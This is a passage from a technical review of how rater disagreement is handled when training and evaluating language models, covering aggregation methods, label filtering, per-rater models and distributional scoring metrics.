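| One rating per response | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | About 260 | −0.039 |

The middle column is an estimate from the survey's totals, because the paper does not report the size of each training set.

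In Ali and colleagues' experiment, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal, which majority voting suppresses. But averaging the ratings also discards the disagreement, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of keeping every rating. The improvement probably came from using the information in all the ratings, whether or not the training data still showed that people had disagreed.

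Majority voting may have done badly because it is poorly suited to a five-point scale. Each response had about three raters. If three people chose among five points at random, they would all choose different points 48% of the time, and a random tie-break would then pick one person's rating. Real raters agree more than that, but many of the "majority" labels must have been just one person's rating. This would explain why majority voting (−0.158) barely beat using one rating per response (−0.146). With three raters and a yes-or-no question, there would be no ties, and majority voting might do better by comparison.

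The small number of unanimous responses could explain their poor result. Ratings varied on about 85% of the responses, which leaves only around 260. DPO trains on pairs of responses, so the number of training examples may have been even smaller. The experiment didn't include a random sample of the same size, which might have done just as badly, so the result doesn't show that unanimous items are poor training data. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) faced a similar trade-off when training a model to recognize moral themes, and accepted noisier labels because a majority vote would have made the training set much smaller.

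### Merged rating scales

In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues merged points of the rating scale and kept every rating, except that they dropped the neutral ones for the two-point scale. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three (disagree, neutral and agree) and 0.198 with two.

Raters always used the five-point scale, so the experiment measures the harm from merging answers afterwards, not from asking a yes-or-no question. Part of that harm may again come from having less data, because merging creates ties, from which DPO can't learn. If raters used all five points equally often, two randomly chosen ratings would differ 80% of the time, or 64% after merging to three points. With neutral ratings removed, only 32% of the original pairs would contain one "agree" and one "disagree".

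The statistical evidence for an advantage of five points over two is clearer than for an advantage over three. The paper reports almost identical p-values for the two comparisons (0.0141 for five against two and 0.0140 for five against three), but the difference between five and two is more than twice as large, and the paper calls only the result for five against three marginal. One of the figures is probably a misprint.

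### What the toxicity score leaves out

A larger fall in toxicity does not mean that a model has learned its raters' views more faithfully. If most raters find blunt jokes harmless, for example, a model that avoids all humour might get a better toxicity score than one that follows their judgment and keeps telling such jokes. To test fidelity, researchers would have to hold back some ratings from training and check whether each model's preferences matched them.

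Ali and colleagues also trained some models only on ratings of emotional awareness, which measured how well a response took account of the user's feelings. These models' toxicity fell by about 0.146, nearly as much as with majority labels for toxicity. Training on toxicity ratings raised the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored as emotionally aware by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for training on emotional awareness. Much of what the models learned seems to have been a general preference for kinder responses, which many different sets of ratings could teach.

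To check GPT-4o-mini's scoring, two experts rated only 50 responses, and their ratings agreed with the model's about 85% of the time. This is reassuring about large differences, such as the one between −0.242 and −0.039, but less so about the 0.013 difference between keeping every rating and averaging them. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by about one percentage point or less on average, however the researchers handled the ratings.

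The choice of raters affected the results less than the choice of method. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's, while models trained on every rating were 0.084 less toxic than those trained on the majority vote. Emotional awareness was 4.9 percentage points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. When Ali and colleagues combined both kinds of rating, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards a response for scoring above the average of several responses to the same prompt, reduced it by only 0.020.

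### Removing disputed items

Other researchers have treated disagreement as noise and removed it. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tested two filters on tweets, news articles and Reddit comments that people had labelled with moral foundations such as care and loyalty. One filter deletes the items with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread:

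$$H = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when all raters agree. For the father's scenario it is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest value possible with three ratings, so that scenario would be among the first removed.

The other filter deletes single labels that look out of place. It places each text in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together. If $a$ is a text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and $b$ is its average distance from texts with the nearest other label, the label's silhouette coefficient is

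$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An "authority" label on a tweet that resembles tweets about harm might have an $a$ of 0.8 and a $b$ of 0.5, which gives −0.375. The filter would delete that label but could keep another rater's "harm" label on the same tweet.

Mokhberian and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the data left after each kind of deletion. Deleting low-silhouette labels improved its scores on all three datasets, while deleting the same amount of data at random did not. Deleting high-entropy items helped with tweets, made little difference with Reddit comments and did not help with news. In the news dataset, each rater had searched an article for only one moral concern, and many passages had just one label. An item with one label always has an entropy of 0, so deleting high-entropy items never removes it, even if the label is wrong.

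These improvements are hard to interpret because the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which also made the test easier. Suppose a model is right on 90% of undisputed items and 60% of disputed ones, and disputed items make up 30% of the data. Its accuracy is 81%. Removing the disputed items from the test set raises its accuracy to 90% without changing the model. A further problem with the silhouette filter is that it keeps labels that similar texts share, which are the easiest for a classifier to predict from the text.

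Filtering can also remove moral disagreement that a developer would want to keep. One of the high-entropy tweets welcomed the arrest of six police officers over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man whom Baltimore police had arrested. Mokhberian and colleagues explain that the tweet's labels depended on whether the rater supported the police. They warn that filters like theirs could remove the judgments of particular groups, and suggest balancing the deletions across groups or prioritizing the labels of minorities.

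### Separating error from difference

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that differences between raters often reflect real subjectivity or several plausible answers. Later researchers have looked for ways to keep those differences while removing mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or slips, and signal when the task makes raters draw on their own beliefs and experiences. They advise researchers to decide where a task falls between the two before choosing a method. This helps with planning, but a task such as rating the father's behaviour produces both kinds of disagreement, often on the same item.

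*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to separate them statistically. It extends MACE, an earlier model that assumes each item has one correct label and estimates how often each rater gives it. *NUTMEG* instead allows one correct label per group of raters. If rater $j$ belongs to group $g$, the chance that she gives item $i$ the label $k$ is

$$P(y_{ij}=k) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[k=T_{ig}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

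Here $T_{ig}$ is the group's label for the item, the bracketed term is 1 if $k$ equals that label and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_j$ is how often the rater answers in earnest. The rest of the time, she picks labels with probabilities $\xi_{jk}$ that don't depend on the item.

Suppose parents usually give a 4 to scenarios in which a parent checks up on a child, and teenagers usually give them a 2. MACE would have to score many people in one of the groups as careless. NUTMEG could record a 4 for parents and a 2 for teenagers, and still give little weight to someone who clicked at random.

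*NUTMEG* works only if the researcher knows which groups matter, and it assumes that everyone in a group who answers sincerely gives the same label. In the surveys of toxicity and offensiveness, people from the same demographic group disagreed almost as often as people from different groups. With such data, *NUTMEG* would treat a parent who sincerely sides with the daughter as a careless rater. Groups based on people's earlier moral ratings might work better than demographic ones. Other methods carry a similar risk. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

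### Models of individual raters

A developer can avoid choosing groups by modelling each rater. According to Mokhberian and colleagues, Davani and colleagues found that training a model for each rater and taking a majority vote of the models' predictions worked better than training on the raters' majority vote. Mokhberian and colleagues add that modelling each rater is impractical for large crowds, in which each person labels few items.

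Álvarez and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, trained a separate copy of BERT on each rater's labels, using six sets of tweets labelled with moral foundations. Most copies predicted their own rater's labels about as well as an ordinary model predicted the combined label, but some did poorly when the rater had labelled few tweets. The copy for one rater with 94 tweets had an F1 score of 13 out of 100, compared with 65 for the ordinary model on the same topic.

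The researchers then gave another model the text of each tweet and the predictions of the individual raters' models. This raised its F1 score on the combined label from 85 to 96 for tweets about Black Lives Matter, from 61 to 88 for tweets about the 2016 US election, and from 16 to 66 for a hate speech dataset.

On the hate speech tweets, the three raters' models had F1 scores of only about 15 each, so it is hard to see how their predictions could have lifted another model's score to 66. If those models made predictions for tweets they had been trained on, their predictions could have repeated memorized labels, which would nearly reveal the combined label. The paper doesn't describe how the training and test data were separated, so this remains possible. Álvarez and Araque acknowledge that it is odd to model individual perspectives and then judge the result by a combined label.

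In another test, they trained models to predict which tweets would divide the raters. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 79% across the six sets, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "god", "racism", "duty" and "democrats" predicted disagreement, while "photo", "wonderful" and "internet" were among those that predicted agreement.

### Scoring a model against the majority label

Accuracy against the majority label favours models trained on majority labels, because it tests them on what they were trained to predict. It also doesn't measure how well a model predicts the split in opinion. If 60% of people find an action acceptable, a model that predicts 60% and one that predicts 99% both count as right when the label is "acceptable" and wrong when it is not.

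The label depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. With panels of three, a model that always predicted this population's majority view would be marked wrong on 35% of such items, because the minority view would win the panel's vote. Researchers might mistake these results for failures of training. Items like the father's have no majority label, and a test that leaves them out doesn't measure performance on the cases where methods of handling disagreement differ most.

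It is fairer to compare the model's probabilities with the raters' shares. For yes-or-no judgments, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) puts each moral dilemma to a language model as many times as there were human raters, then takes the difference between the shares of people and of the model's answers that call the action acceptable. For more than two options, the Manhattan distance adds up the differences for every option. The Wasserstein distance also takes account of their order, by comparing the share of answers at or below each point of the scale:

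$$\text{Manhattan} = \sum_k |p_k-q_k| \qquad \text{Wasserstein} = \sum_k |P_k-Q_k|$$

$P_k$ is the share of the raters' answers at point $k$ or below, and $Q_k$ is the share of the model's probability at those points. The table compares five predictions with the father's ratings, and lower scores are better.

| Prediction | Error in the mean | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third each on 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
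| An equal share on all five points | 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Certain of 3 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Half on 1 and half on 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Certain of 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Comparing means makes four of these predictions look perfect, although one of them splits the population between 1 and 5. Manhattan distance gives that split prediction the same score as a confident 1, while Wasserstein distance scores the confident 1 as worse. A uniform prediction over the five points beats a confident 3 on both distances, so researchers should check that a trained model does better than a prediction that ignores the item.

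These distances can also favor overconfident models when each item has few raters. Suppose 90% of people find an action acceptable, and three of them rate it. All three will accept it 73% of the time, which makes the observed share 100%. On average, a model that correctly predicts 90% will differ from the observed share by 15 percentage points, while one that wrongly predicts 100% will differ by only 10.

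Cross-entropy, which is also the loss for training on soft labels, does not have this fault, because on average the true shares give the lowest score. But when raters disagree, even a perfect prediction scores above 0. A perfect prediction for the father scores 1.10, while a model that gives only 60% to the right answer on a unanimous item scores 0.51. Subtracting the entropy of the raters' answers gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction on any item.

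Other measures compare a model with one rater at a time. A developer can report the average error over all raters, or the score for the raters whose judgments the model predicts least accurately. The latter score shows whether the model consistently gets some people's judgments wrong despite a good average.

### Predicting how raters will answer

The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a competition to predict both the distribution of labels and each rater's own answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which drew entries from 15 teams and replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distances. In the table, lower numbers are better, and the baseline always gives the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data.

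| Task | Raters | Distribution: best | Distribution: baseline | Individual: best | Individual: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Same meaning, −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The best systems clearly beat the baseline everywhere except on individual judgments of irony, where the error rate fell only from 31.6% to 28.9%. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made this task difficult, but the improvement was larger on the sarcasm task, which had even more raters. In the two tasks with four raters, each rater had labelled nearly all the items and written explanations, which the best systems used. Few moral datasets contain that much information about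 each rater.

Predictions of the distribution of irony labels may already be fairly close to the best achievable accuracy. A Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that the predicted share of "yes" answers was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Most items had around five raters, and with so few, chance alone would put the observed share for an evenly divided item about 19 points away from the true 50% on average. No model could do much better than that on such items. One of the two systems tied for first place had trained directly on the distance used to score it. This tends to improve the score but could also lead to the overconfidence described above.

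The three systems that ranked highest overall predicted each rater's answer first and then combined the answers into a distribution. One of them, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), showed a large language model ten examples of a rater's earlier labels before asking how that person would label a new item. Such examples greatly improved the winning system, while demographic information made almost no difference. This is consistent with the surveys of rater groups, although demographic details did help one smaller model. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these methods predict new raters' answers.

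None of the four tasks involved moral judgment. *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) used tweets and Reddit comments labelled with moral foundations, and arguments labelled with values such as politeness. Falk and Lapesa trained RoBERTa on either majority labels or soft labels. In the table, distance is the average gap between the model's probability for a label and the share of raters who chose it. The last column covers the 20% of raters whom the model matched worst.

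| Texts | Trained on | Distance | F1, majority label | F1, worst-matched raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Majority labels | 0.119 | 0.828 | 0.540 |
| Tweets | Soft labels | 0.117 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Reddit comments | Majority labels | 0.113 | 0.730 | 0.665 |
| Reddit comments | Soft labels | 0.103 | 0.712 | 0.620 |
| Arguments | Majority labels | 0.134 | 0.639 | 0.519 |
| Arguments | Soft labels | 0.122 | 0.634 | 0.526 |

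On all three datasets, majority training predicts the majority label better, while training on soft labels comes closer to the share of raters who chose each label. Neither method is consistently better for the raters whose labels the model matches worst. Most of the differences are small, and the comparison slightly favours majority training, because Falk and Lapesa averaged the predictions of five majority-trained models but used single soft-label models. A drawback of soft labels on Reddit comments was that the model's predictions remained uncertain for items on which the raters had agreed.

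In the same study, Flan-T5, a language model that writes out its labels, had an F1 score of 0.46 on tweets when trained on every rater's labels and 0.68 when trained on majority labels. Training on every rater's labels has the same target probabilities as training on soft labels, so the low score probably came from how this model learned or produced its answers. The same model scored 0.79 when Falk and Lapesa trained it to write how many raters out of 30 would choose each label.

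Large opinion surveys avoid the problem of having few raters per item. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a language model with one billion parameters on the distributions of answers to American survey questions about politics, religion and other topics. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between its answer distributions and those of respondents from 0.22 to 0.13. Making all the untrained model's answers less confident by the same factor reduced the distance to 0.17. Correcting overconfidence could therefore account for about half of the improvement, while the rest required learning something about people's opinions.

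Training on one topic nearly always brought the model closer to people's answers on other topics, but it lowered accuracy on most subjects in a general knowledge test. In a second experiment, after Jo trained the model on the distribution of short answers from a television quiz, it tended to tell jokes without their punchlines. These results come from one small model, and opinion questions may be easier to generalize from than moral scenarios in which a single detail can change the verdict.

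Training models to reason can make them worse at predicting disagreement between raters. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) examined models trained to reason with verifiable rewards, which reinforce answers that a program can check. This kind of reasoning significantly harmed predictions of disagreement on items that divided people, and the models predicted the majority's answer better than the proportion of raters who chose each answer. The training may well have this effect because it rewards finding one right answer.

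Averages over a whole dataset can hide such failures. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models can look similar to people on clear moral choices but differ sharply from them on contested ones. Researchers can reveal this difference by reporting results separately for items with high and low agreement.

A model could match the raters' labels perfectly without sharing their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with people on questions about everyday morality, duty and justice. The strongest models usually gave the same verdict as the human majority, but the reasons they selected differed systematically from those people selected. Two raters might both give the father a 2, one because his daughter has a right to privacy and the other because spying on her could damage her trust in him, but a soft label would not record that difference.
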